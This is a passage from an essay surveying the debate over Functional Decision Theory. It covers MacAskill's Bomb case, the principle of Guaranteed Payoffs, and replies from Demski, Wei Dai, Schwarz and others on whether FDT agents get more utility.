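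With the usual payoffs, however, a very weak dependence is enough. Suppose that the predictor fills the box for Scots only if most Scots take one box, and that Fiona thinks there is a 1% chance that the readers of the fairy tale would tip the balance. Taking one box costs her $1,000, and it raises the expected contents of the box by

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

So she should take one box, whereas Armstrong would have her take both. Both sides are sympathetic to FDT and agree about the physical facts, so their disagreement bears out MacAskill's complaint that FDT's recommendations are indeterminate.

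Demski sympathizes with the complaint, saying that theories like FDT seem to recommend taking both boxes more often than he would like. Simple formal versions of them also go wrong when the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction herself. She then treats the prediction as a known fact and takes both boxes, and a predictor who can foresee this leaves box B empty. Demski regards such cases as requirements that a future account of logical dependence should meet, not as reasons to give up. This is a reasonable research plan, but it implies that the theory Yudkowsky and Soares published does not settle these cases.

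### From a lesion to a predictor by small steps

MacAskill objects that there is no sharp line between lesions and predictors, which FDT treats differently. He first imagines a physical process *S*, such as a lesion, that makes people more likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. Here FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then supposes that *S* affects the money through another agent, who examines *S* and fills box B if she sees that it will make the decision-maker take one box. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT would now take one box, because someone is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that adding an agent to the causal chain should matter so much, and asks what FDT would recommend if she only partly understood what she was doing.

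A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied that FDT does not have this consequence, because whether Fiona has *S* does not depend on her decision, even if a predictor looks only at *S*. Fiona should therefore take both boxes in either version. Bentham's Bulldog, who rejects FDT, interprets it the same way in his gene example. This reading seems better, because Yudkowsky and Soares care about whether the predictor models the agent's reasoning, and a predictor who looks only at *S* need not do that.

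MacAskill has another version that avoids this reply. In a series of cases, *S* gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor with a model of Fiona. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end, so somewhere in between, a tiny physical change in *S* must reverse the recommendation. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

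Several people answered that every theory that tells agents to maximise something has such switching points. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another has an expected value of 1, Demski notes, a very small change can reverse their order. The MIRI employee gave the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels, who switches when the price of one creeps past the price of the other. Armstrong applied the point to Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the probability that Fiona faces a real predictor and not something like a lesion. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is better by $979,000. If the process is like a lesion, taking one box is worse by $1,000. The advantage of taking one box is then

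*p* × $979,000 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $980,000 − $1,000

As *p* rises past about 0.1%, the best choice switches from two boxes to one.

This is a good answer to anyone who objects to sudden changes in what an agent should do. But MacAskill could also object to a sudden change in how much is at stake.

 

The traveller's stakes change gradually with the facts. When she switches hotels, the two are equally good value, so it hardly matters which she picks. The same is true of Fiona when *p* is about 0.1%. In other cases a small change in the facts changes the stakes sharply, as when one more gram on a steel beam brings down a bridge. This can happen in MacAskill's series, because Fiona may know every physical detail of *S*, which leaves no uncertainty for *p* to measure. If dependence is all or nothing, a tiny change in *S* then takes the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000.

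A sudden change in the stakes is not absurd in itself, as the beam shows. Demski argues that CDT has the same feature, because a small physical change can alter what causes what, as when cutting a thin wire makes a switch useless. An engineer can say what happens when a beam buckles, and anyone can test whether a wire carries a current, but nobody has said what physical fact would mark the point at which *S* begins to compute Fiona's function.

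Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid the jump by saying that dependence comes in degrees, as they suggest when they discuss imperfect models. The advantage of one-boxing would then rise smoothly through the series, and the comparison with hotel prices would fit. But they would need to say how strongly a half-finished predictor depends on Fiona's function, which requires the measure of similarity that Bentham's Bulldog says they can't have.

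## The Bomb case and the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs

In his best-known objection, MacAskill grants that FDT gives definite advice in a simple case but argues that nobody should follow it.

The researcher Carl Shulman prompted MacAskill to write *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Shulman had suggested a way to explore the disagreement between academic decision theorists and the rationality community, the loose group around LessWrong, without taking much of anyone's time. MacAskill apologised that the result was sloppier than a philosophy paper, said he was not much of a decision theorist, and asked readers to take the critique as a sign of respect for FDT's developers. Demski's comments on the draft contain some of the most careful replies.

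### The case and the argument

In MacAskill's case, called Bomb, an agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb. If she takes Left, the bomb will go off and she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to predict her choice. If the simulation chose Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it chose Left, the predictor put nothing in Left. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note saying that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

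The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows she will never meet anyone else or face another choice that somebody has predicted. So she can't gain anything later by acting on principle now.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes Left. She reasons that if her decision function output "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, in which case there would be no bomb and she would save $100. His argument against FDT can be set out like this:

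1. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should take the act that pays most. (MacAskill calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.)
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that the bomb is in Left, that taking Left will kill her, and that taking Right will cost her $100.
3. Burning to death is worse for her than losing $100.
4. So she should take Right.
5. FDT tells her to take Left.
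6. A theory that tells an agent to do something she shouldn't do is false.
7. So FDT is false.

MacAskill thinks FDT's advice to take Left is implausible even without the principle, and much less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT. He intends the principle to explain what is wrong with FDT's advice.

### The sums before and after

Defenders of FDT point out that an agent who is disposed to take Left will almost certainly never see the bomb. Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. Assume that she takes Left whenever it is empty, and that the predictor was forecasting what she would do on seeing a bomb. Before she has observed anything, her two policies have these average costs:

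Take Left even if it holds a bomb: 10<sup>−24</sup> × *D*

Pay if Left holds a bomb: (1 − 10<sup>−24</sup>) × $100, or almost exactly $100

The first policy is cheaper unless *D* exceeds about $10<sup>26</sup>, nearly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing a billion dollars, the first policy costs her a millionth of a billionth of a dollar on average.

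Once she has seen the bomb, the comparison is different:

Take Left: *D*

Take Right: $100

Nobody disputes either calculation. The parties disagree about which one should guide her when she is standing in front of the boxes.

A commenter on a later defence of FDT suggested that some people might regard death or torture as infinitely bad. If *D* is infinite, a follower of FDT pays the $100 too. But someone with these values could not accept even a tiny risk of such a death for money, so she couldn't cross a road to collect $100. Few people have such values, and MacAskill could replace the bomb with a lesser harm for those who do.

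### Whether she can be certain

Many Bayesians hold that an agent should never give an empirical claim a probability of exactly 1, because no later evidence could then change her mind. If they are right, premise 2 is false and Guaranteed Payoffs never applies to cases like Bomb. MacAskill replies that this depends on what we count as evidence, since an agent gives probability 1 to whatever is part of her evidence. He also says that we could state a similar principle for agents who are nearly certain.

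He doesn't state that principle, and it is harder to formulate than one might expect. It has to take account of the stakes, because an act that is nearly certain to pay most can still be a bad choice. It might have a 99.9% chance of gaining the agent a dollar and a 0.1% chance of losing her a million. The obvious way to account for the stakes is to use expected utility, calculated with the agent's present probabilities. If *p* is her present probability that the bomb is real, Left has an expected cost of *p* × *D* and Right costs $100. With *D* at a billion dollars, she should take Right as long as *p* is above one in ten million.

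So MacAskill doesn't need certainty. But the revised principle requires the agent to use her present probabilities for what is in the box and to keep them the same whichever act she is considering, and a follower of FDT does neither. The exact version implicitly requires the same, though this is harder to see because only one possibility is left.

Others wondered how sure the agent could be about the rest of the story. One commenter said that in her place he would trust his eyes about the bomb and doubt what he had heard about the predictor's record. Such doubts also matter to a follower of FDT. Suppose Fiona thinks there is a small chance *δ* that the predictor was only guessing, and so was wrong half the time. Being disposed to take Left then costs her at least

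*δ* × ½ × *D*

on average. With *D* at a billion dollars, this is more than $100 once *δ* is above one in five million. Nobody could reasonably be surer than that about a long-dead stranger's methods, so a real follower of FDT would pay. This is reassuring about how such people would behave, but it doesn't rescue the theory. MacAskill stipulates the error rate, and if FDT is a correct account of rational choice it should also give the right answer when the agent knows that rate.

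### What else the principle condemns

Guaranteed Payoffs is weaker than dominance, the principle most two-boxers rely on in Newcomb's problem. Dominance says that an agent should prefer one act to another if it does better in every state she can't affect. Followers of EDT reject dominance when the agent's act is evidence about which state is actual. Guaranteed Payoffs applies only when she already knows which state is actual, so her act gives her no further evidence about it. CDT and EDT therefore both satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, and a commenter who complained that it simply assumes CDT was mistaken.

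Guaranteed Payoffs still leads to two-boxing if we add one more assumption. If the agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem could look inside box B, Guaranteed Payoffs would require her to take both boxes whatever she saw. The added assumption is that she should do now what she knows she ought to do after looking, which means she should take both boxes without looking. A one-boxer who follows EDT must reject this assumption, whereas a follower of FDT rejects Guaranteed Payoffs itself.

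The principle also rules out leaving the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb and paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker is already in the city and certain that paying will cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. Armstrong and several other commenters took this as evidence against the principle, since they thought it obvious that she should pay.

MacAskill accepts the consequence, saying that in such cases the act is irrational even though it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks it irrational to pay, and adds that the hitchhiker should bind herself beforehand if she can. When a reader asked whether he would pay, he said it would depend on his own psychology. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally later. Anyone who accepts CDT or EDT without qualification must agree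 that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay if she cares only about her own money.

Most people probably feel that she should pay. But she made a promise to someone who saved her life, and that is hard to forget even when we are told that she is entirely selfish. Intuitions about the case are therefore weak evidence against a principle about self-interest. In Bomb, nobody is left whom the agent could owe anything.

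### The lost bet

Demski sees nothing strange in taking Left. In the problem as stated, agents who do so will almost never meet a bomb, so the odds are a trillion trillion to one that they do better than agents who pay. He compares the objection to a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then calls it irrational. We should judge a bet by the chances when it was made, even if it loses.

The MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* compared MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it. Both this comparison and the one with the gambler leave out the order of events in Bomb. The gambler bet before the dice fell and the passengers boarded before the crash, but the agent in Bomb chooses after seeing the bomb. We would expect the gambler to take back her stake if she could do so after seeing a losing roll.

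The MIRI employee had another example, which does have the right order. A predictor offers to bet on a fair coin at two dollars to one. After the toss, the loser can pay or back out, and nothing else in the agent's life depends on what she does. But the predictor pays when he loses only if he predicts that she would pay when she loses. If she is the sort of person who pays, the bet is worth

½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

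to her on average. If she is the sort who backs out, it is worth nothing, because she never collects. Once she has lost, Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to back out. Since such a person couldn't profit from any bet of this kind, the employee found it hard to see the principle as a requirement of rationality.

This argument is better than the one about the plane, but it doesn't settle the matter. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs can agree that it would be useful to be a person who pays, and still deny that it is rational to hand over the dollar after losing. The example also shares some of the hitchhiker case's problem, because people think badly of anyone who refuses to honour a bet.

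Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the idea that Bomb is too rare to matter. He says a theory of rational choice has to give the right answer in every situation, so one wrong answer refutes it, however unlikely the situation. One reader had compared Bomb to a lottery ticket that happens to win, which doesn't show that people should buy lottery tickets. Another replied that the agent in Bomb can see the bomb, and that anyone who could see that a ticket was going to win should buy it.

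Demski's reply rests on judging an agent by the prior expected utility of her policy. MacAskill finds this standard unattractive. Suppose someone used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill thinks it would be absurd for this person to order avocado, as he would if he went by his earlier probabilities.

Demski answers that this misreads the standard. The best policy by the earlier probabilities is to taste both and order whichever he likes, so the man orders hummus. People who judge policies this way still use what they learn. Their advice differs from ordinary advice only when somebody's prediction depends on how the agent would respond to an observation. That happens in Bomb but not at lunch, where nobody is predicting the man's order.

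### How the agent came to be there

Demski also objects to how MacAskill poses the problem. He thinks nobody should state a decision problem without "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario". He calls this the problem's construction, and he would judge agents by how well they handle all of it. In Bomb, the construction includes a predictor who almost never errs. If 10<sup>24</sup> agents disposed to take Left go through it, about one will burn and the rest will keep their money. If the agents are disposed to pay, almost all of them will lose $100.

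The predictor's presence changes what FDT recommends. Without the predictor, Left is simply deadly and Right costs $100, so followers of FDT pay like everyone else. Demski says that followers of CDT or EDT see this as the same problem as Bomb, while followers of FDT see it as a completely different one. He also notes that the case needs uncertainty at the start. If the predictor could never be wrong, an agent who takes Left on seeing a bomb would never see one, and it would be unclear what we were supposed to imagine.

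He adds that the reasoning requires no strange suppositions about mathematics. One can draw Bomb as a single-player game with a branching tree of possible events. FDT's advice is the best strategy for the tree as a whole. CDT's advice comes from a further requirement, that the player's choice at each point also be the best one for the remaining part of the tree. Game theorists call this subgame optimality.

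So Demski can say precisely what taking Left is best for, but it is less clear where the construction should begin. Suppose Fiona once thought two kinds of predictor were equally likely. One is the predictor in Bomb. The other never uses bombs, but charges $100 to anyone who would take Left on seeing a bomb in the first predictor's game. Before Fiona knows which predictor exists, a disposition to take Left saves her $100 if it is the first and costs her $100 if it is the second. On average she gains nothing and runs a tiny risk of burning. Once she learns that the predictor is the first kind, the same disposition saves her almost $100.

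A judge who starts from the earlier point will tell her to take Right, and one who starts from the later point will tell her to take Left. The MIRI employee said that FDT agents are meant to do well from the "natural" starting point, which reasonably describes how people usually read such puzzles. But nobody has said what makes a starting point natural, and here the agent's life depends on the answer. Guaranteed Payoffs avoids this difficulty because it always starts from what the agent knows when she chooses.

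### What the simulation saw

The predictor in Bomb simulates the agent, but MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, raised this question in a comment and thought everything depended on the answer.

If the simulated agent saw that Left was empty, she took it. The predictor then expected the real agent to take Left and meant to leave it empty. A real agent who finds a bomb there can conclude that the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion. Nobody has predicted what she would do on seeing a bomb, so she has nothing to gain by taking Left. Dai says UDT recommends Right here, as do the other theories.

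If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the agent who sees one now can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Dai imagines that she is selfish in a particular way: she cares only about what happens to *her*, whichever of the two she is. Let *s* be the probability that she is the simulation. The simulation ends as soon as she chooses, so in that case neither box costs her anything. Her expected costs are

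Left: (1 − *s*) × *D*

Right: (1 − *s*) × $100

However likely it is that she is the simulation, as long as she isn't certain of it, Right is better.

Followers of UDT can't reason like this. They rank whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark which of the people in it is "me". In effect, Dai said, UDT forces an agent to be altruistic towards her copies. He concluded that a version of the Bomb argument works, at least against applying UDT to human beings, because people plausibly have selfish values of this kind. He didn't think the argument worked against applying UDT to an AI, since he saw no good reason to build one with such values.

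Another commenter replied that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left, so the intuition in favour of Right only shows that she missed a chance to do so. Dai agreed that she would want to, but said she could still answer that she hadn't bound herself and that, given her values, it was now rational to take Right. He wasn't sure how to respond to this unless somebody could show that those values were mistaken. The other commenter accepted the point.

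This is a substantial concession from Dai, who first proposed UDT. It doesn't amount to accepting Guaranteed Payoffs, because his selfish agent isn't certain that she is real, and he still thinks UDT's advice is right for agents who don't favour themselves over their copies.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

Some defenders of FDT go further and deny premise 2. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that MacAskill is wrong to say the agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. A simulated agent would see the same bomb and read the same note, so the agent can't know whether she is real or simulated.

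The post compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical white rooms, depending on the toss of a fair coin. In front of him is a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads, and a $100 fine if it landed tails. He should take the box, since it is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average. It would be pointless to ask him whether he should take it *if the coin landed tails*, because he has no way of knowing that it did. According to the post, MacAskill's question about Bomb has the same fault.

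Bentham's Bulldog replies that he knows he isn't the simulation, because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and he is. This depends on a disputed view about consciousness, since some people think that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would be conscious too. He also replies that if he were the simulation, he would care about himself and not about the real person's $100, which is the same as Dai's point about selfish agents.

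A commenter on the 2025 post gave a simpler answer, in which the predictor works out what the agent would do by studying her brain rather than by running a simulation. The agent then has no particular reason to think that she might be simulated, but her choice still depends on the same decision function as the prediction, so FDT still appears to recommend Left. Another commenter agreed that FDT doesn't require agents to wonder whether they are in a simulation. Armstrong had earlier said that the agent should take Left if the predictor simulates her, because she is then almost certainly the simulation, and Right if the predictor used some other method. If that is the reason for taking Left, it differs from the reason Yudkowsky and Soares would give.

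The simulation doesn't clearly help even in MacAskill's original version. Suppose the agent isn't selfish in Dai's sense and wants to spare the real person both the fire and the fee. If she expects to take Left, Armstrong is right about her. The simulated agent always sees a bomb, but the real agent sees one only when the predictor has gone wrong, so if she sees a bomb, she is almost certainly simulated. Taking Left is then good even by CDT's standards, since it will cause the predictor to leave the real box empty.

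But if she expects to pay, the simulated agent and the real one will both see a bomb, and she should think she is about equally likely to be either. Taking Left then has about a 50% chance each of saving $100 and of burning a real person to death, so by CDT's standards she should pay. Uncertainty about being simulated therefore supports whatever the agent already expected to do. To recommend Left to everyone, a defender of FDT must also claim that the two choices have to be considered together, as outputs of one function, which is the part of FDT that MacAskill rejects.

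### Repairing the case

A predictor who always leaves a note truthfully stating her prediction will be wrong every time about an agent who always does the opposite. A commenter on the 2025 post concluded that a predictor with an error rate of 10<sup>−24</sup> can't always leave truthful notes for every possible agent. He argued that we therefore need to know how often notes appear and how often they are true, and that FDT recommends Right on most ways of filling in these details.

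He is right that the original case is underspecified, but this is easy to fix. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) credits Armstrong with noticing the problem and offers a cleaner version called Bomb\*. There is no note, and the agent can see the bomb through the side of the box. The predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and put one there only if the forecast was "Right". The other box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. This replaces the $100 charge, since money may be of little use to the last person in the universe. The predictor no longer announces a prediction that an agent could falsify by doing the opposite, and an agent who follows FDT still takes Left.

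Another complaint is that people may recoil from FDT's advice in Bomb because they are bad at thinking about tiny chances of horrible outcomes. One of MacAskill's commenters imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning the person who presses it to death. He thought most people wouldn't press it, though they accept far greater risks every day for much less. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less reliable.

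Suppose we do this, and let the predictor be wrong 5% of the time. The average costs beforehand are

Take Left even if it holds the fine: 0.05 × $1,000 = $50

Pay $100 if Left holds the fine: 0.95 × $100 = $95

FDT still recommends Left. One in twenty of its followers will see a $1,000 fine in Left and take it when she could have paid $100. This is much less shocking than burning to death, so the commenter was probably right that the original case is persuasive partly because it is horrifying. The new case also avoids the objection that Bomb almost never happens. But the agent still knowingly chooses the larger loss, which violates MacAskill's principle as clearly as before.

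### Legs for lives

The argument continued on LessWrong for years. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), Heighn argued that taking Left is correct because people who would take it almost never find a bomb there. In the comments, an advocate of UDT said that the two sides were reading different problems. Most readers assume that the situation in a thought experiment is really happening. Someone who thinks in terms of policies doesn't, because a policy specifies what to do in every situation, including ones that will never arise, and a predictor can examine those parts of the policy too. A critic replied that if something is happening to him, it is real. In Bomb the critic's reply is stronger, since MacAskill says that the agent is looking at the bomb, and with a fallible predictor that can happen to anyone.

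Bentham's Bulldog, who posts on LessWrong as omnizoid, then attacked FDT with a case that did not rely on a rare mistake. He imagined a predictor who creates only those people who, she predicts, will cut off their own legs once they exist. Everyone would rather exist without legs than not exist. Heighn accepted that a follower of FDT would cut off her legs. He explained that the predictor also runs her decision function, and that she would not be created if its output there were to refuse. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023), omnizoid answered that people make decisions only after they exist, when there is no longer any chance that they won't exist. A commenter suggested that the dispute depended on whether one can be mistaken about one's own existence, as a simulated person might be.

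His 2026 version avoids that question. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor simulates each person to find out whether, thirty years after waking, he will painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time and wakes only the people who she predicts will do it. Let *W* be the value of waking up and *L* the cost of losing the leg. Judged beforehand, the two policies are worth

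Cut off the leg: 0.999 × (*W* − *L*)

Keep it: 0.001 × *W*

The first is better whenever *W* is more than about 1.001 times *L*. So a follower of FDT will saw off his leg if the thirty years and whatever follows are worth even slightly more to him than the leg. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because the man has already been awake for thirty years and sawing off his leg can't change that.

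| Case | What the agent has already received | What FDT tells her to give up | How often her followers face the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | nothing | her life | once in 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Lost coin bet | nothing | $1 | half the time |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | rescue from the desert | $1,000 | 99% of the time |
| Leg after thirty years | waking up | a leg | 99.9% of the time |

A defender of FDT can't call the man with the saw an unlucky gambler, since nearly everyone who follows the theory will end up doing what he does. But unlike the agent in Bomb, he has received something in return, so his position is much closer to the hitchhiker's. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay but the man should keep his leg needs to explain the difference. The difference may be that the hitchhiker made a promise and the driver will enjoy the money, but those aren't an FDT follower's reasons for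 paying.

### The premise in dispute

Few of these replies challenge the logic of MacAskill's argument. Some people deny that FDT recommends Left, and they are right about certain readings of the original case, but not about Bomb\*. Others deny that the agent knows what will happen to her, but this denial is no longer plausible once the predictor studies her brain instead of simulating it. Demski challenges premise 1, the point still in dispute after the case is repaired. He would accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for agents who were certain from the start of the problem, but he sees no reason to accept it for an agent who began uncertain and has since learned how things turned out.

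*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to avoid this problem by giving up the word "rational". It proposes that we resolve, once and for all, to do whatever we would have wanted to commit ourselves to beforehand. Someone who has done this takes Left in Bomb\* out of loyalty to her past self, and can admit that the choice is irrational. The author doesn't prefer this framing but hopes that critics will find it easier to accept. They could keep Guaranteed Payoffs as a principle about rational acts, while followers of FDT would go on behaving as they do now.

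Heighn holds that asking what to do in a situation is the same as asking what kind of agent to be in it, because only an agent whose decision procedure outputs "Left" can take Left. omnizoid calls this the crux of their disagreement and says that Heighn asserts it without argument. According to omnizoid, a predictor can reward people in advance for something foolish they will do later, but the act is still foolish when they do it.

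## Whether agents who follow FDT get more utility

Defenders of FDT often answer cases like Bomb by pointing out that following the theory pays. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the argument from utility. In outline:

1. If followers of one theory of choice reliably get more utility than followers of its rivals, that theory is the better account of rational choice.
2. Followers of FDT get at least as much utility as followers of CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and more in some.
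3. So FDT is a better account of rational choice than CDT or EDT.

In support of the first premise, they ask us to imagine hearing that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think everyone should agree this is great news, because she will get more of what she wants. They think it would be odd if another theory were correct and parents had to keep their children from believing it.

One-boxers used a simpler version of this argument long before FDT, asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. The usual answer, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to Gibbard and Harper in 1978 and David Lewis in 1981, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor gives a million dollars to people she expects to leave $1,000 behind, so people who do that get rich. On this view, two-boxers never had a chance at the million and did the best they could with the boxes in front of them.

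Yudkowsky and Soares think this answer was reasonable while EDT was the main alternative, because EDT's advice in the smoking lesion case gave two-boxers a separate reason to call their opponents irrational. They compare EDT with "alphabetical decision theory", on which an agent chooses whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make the theory's followers rich, but this wouldn't impress anyone, because the theory does badly in almost every other case. A follower of FDT, however, takes one box and also smokes, so two-boxers can't use the lesion case against FDT, and if they call one-boxing irrational without another argument, they assume what they need to show.

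That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the answer as an argument for two-boxing. Most two-boxers don't need it for that, because they can already argue that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. They use the answer to explain why ending up poorer doesn't refute their view. To persuade them, Yudkowsky and Soares need a sense of "getting more utility" that two-boxers have reason to care about.

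### Which agents to compare

MacAskill complains in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing how they measure an agent's success. Sometimes they compare how much utility an agent gets over her lifetime, and sometimes how much she would get on average if she faced one problem repeatedly. Elsewhere they write of what theories achieve in practice, or of utility "in expectation" without saying whose expectation or at what time. Their most careful claims concern only fair problems.

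The measure matters a great deal in transparent Newcomb. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the payoffs are:

| Agents compared | CDT or EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| those who see both boxes full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| those who see box B empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| all who play, on average | $11,000 | $990,010 |

Agents who follow FDT never do better than other agents who see the same boxes. They do better on average only because they see a full box 99% of the time, while agents who follow CDT or EDT see one only 1% of the time. Whether this should count in FDT's favour depends on what an agent controls, which philosophers have long disputed.

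Schwarz makes the same point about blackmail. Someone who has already received the letter does much better by following CDT, although followers of FDT receive fewer letters. In a later comment he suggested testing theories on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT would generally do better on this test, but admits he can't prove that it is the right test. He also thinks it makes some sense to ask which theory an engineer should build into an agent with her whole life ahead of her.

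Expected utility isn't a neutral way to compare the theories either. Each theory calculates it differently and recommends whatever does best by its own calculation, so MacAskill thinks that claiming FDT does better in the familiar cases begs the question.

He replies that the theory he would want the daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. A commenter found this last example baffling, since her genes are settled at birth and no decision theory can change them.

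The commenter is right if we are asking what the theory would do for the daughter. But Yudkowsky and Soares asked what would be good *news*, and in a world like that of the smoking lesion, hearing that one's daughter doesn't want to smoke would be good news. EDT judges things by how glad we would be to hear of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject that method. They would do better to ask which theory a parent should teach, because that question is about the effects of teaching, and a follower of CDT can take it seriously.

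### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, since someone could scan people's brains and punish whoever follows FDT. They limit their claim to problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only about what the agent will do, not how she decides. They have not found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they can't define fairness formally.

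Yudkowsky and Soares use an example in a footnote to show why it is hard to compare agents fairly. Suppose someone punishes any player who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their example of an agent who follows FDT. Fiona always loses this game, while an agent who follows CDT might win. The game seems rigged against Fiona, even though the punishment depends only on what the player does. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her results with those of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

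Schwarz asks what "depends" means in their definition of a fair problem. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would be different if she acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz thinks there may be a reading on which agents who follow FDT do get more utility in the long run in many fair problems, though not all. But he thinks this reading is "tailored to FDT", so it can't provide independent evidence for the theory.

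A commenter on Schwarz's post described a case, which Schwarz then clarified, where FDT seems to lose even though no one checks which theory the agent follows. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. Later she asks him to give back $9, and convinces him that when she paid him, she had just read the FDT paper and worked out that FDT would tell him to return the money. This amused her so much that she paid him in full. Otherwise she would have given him only $10.

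Alice treats Fred the same way whether he follows FDT or CDT. If he follows FDT, he reasons that if he returns the $9, he would have received $20 and ends up with $11, but if he keeps it, he would have received only $10. So he returns it. If he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20.

Yudkowsky and Soares could call this problem unfair, because what Alice pays depends on what FDT recommends, which isn't Fred's own behaviour if he follows CDT. But by that standard, a problem can be unfair just because CDT followers benefit from what FDT followers are known to do. There may be many such problems in a world where some people follow CDT and others follow FDT.

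### Demski's definition of success

Demski agrees that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" on fairness. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, he proposes defining success with the single-player game trees he also used to discuss Bomb. A strategy for such a game is a policy in UDT's sense. One way to include a predictor is to treat the predictor's model of the agent as an earlier choice by the same player. In transparent Newcomb, the player first chooses inside the model, where both boxes appear full. Chance then determines whether the predictor reads that choice correctly. If box B is full, the player chooses again with the same information, so every strategy prescribes the same choice both times.

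In these games, the most successful strategy is the one with the highest prior expected utility. UDT selects that strategy, so nobody can expect to do better than someone who follows UDT. Demski thinks this removes the need to define fairness, because a game tree doesn't represent the theory behind a player's acts and so can't include a predictor who punishes people for following CDT.

This gives MacAskill the precise measure he asked for. It won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who judges each choice by its effects from then on and can define success the same way. It also covers less than Yudkowsky and Soares claimed. Demski's games have only one player and leave out uncertainty about mathematics, which was a major reason for developing FDT. He also mostly doesn't endorse the claim that FDT does better where it differs from UDT.

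### Procreation

Schwarz describes a case in which he thinks people who follow FDT have worse lives. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant probability that the man would not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT, he should have children.

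We can put numbers on this. Say that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 60, and not existing 0. Let *r* be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended childlessness. The two recommendations are then worth

Have children: 60

Stay childless: (1 − *r*) × 100

If *r* is above 40%, a follower of FDT has children and gets 60. A follower of CDT with the same father would stay childless and get 100.

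One commenter replied that the story is impossible. If every man in the family exists only because his father followed FDT and had children, there must have been a first man whose existence didn't depend on this. He would have stayed childless, and the rest would never have been born. Another commenter pointed out that the father's reason for having children can't be the same as the son's unless the father's existence depended on the choice too. Schwarz answered that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice but isn't certain of any of this, and that CDT and EDT can handle such a belief.

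A third commenter thought the comparison unfair, because a follower of CDT can stay childless and have a good life, while a follower of FDT who stayed childless would never have been born. But this describes the son's options in FDT's terms. Both men already exist, so a causal decision theorist would say that either could stay childless and have a good life.

The case does expose a gap in the argument from utility. An engineer designing one man would want him to stay childless, whatever his father did. She might choose differently if she were designing the whole family, because her design would then affect whether the later generations existed. Followers of FDT consider what would happen if FDT gave different advice to everyone who follows it, including a man's father. They may therefore count benefits that go to other people or lie in the past, and an agent who acts for the sake of these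 benefits can end up worse off than one who ignores them.

### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz gives a simpler counterexample that he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent can again take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that holds $1,000. This time, a demon has tried to find out what she would do in *Newcomb's problem*. The opaque box is empty if the demon concluded that she would take one box there, and holds $1,000,000 if it concluded that she would take both.

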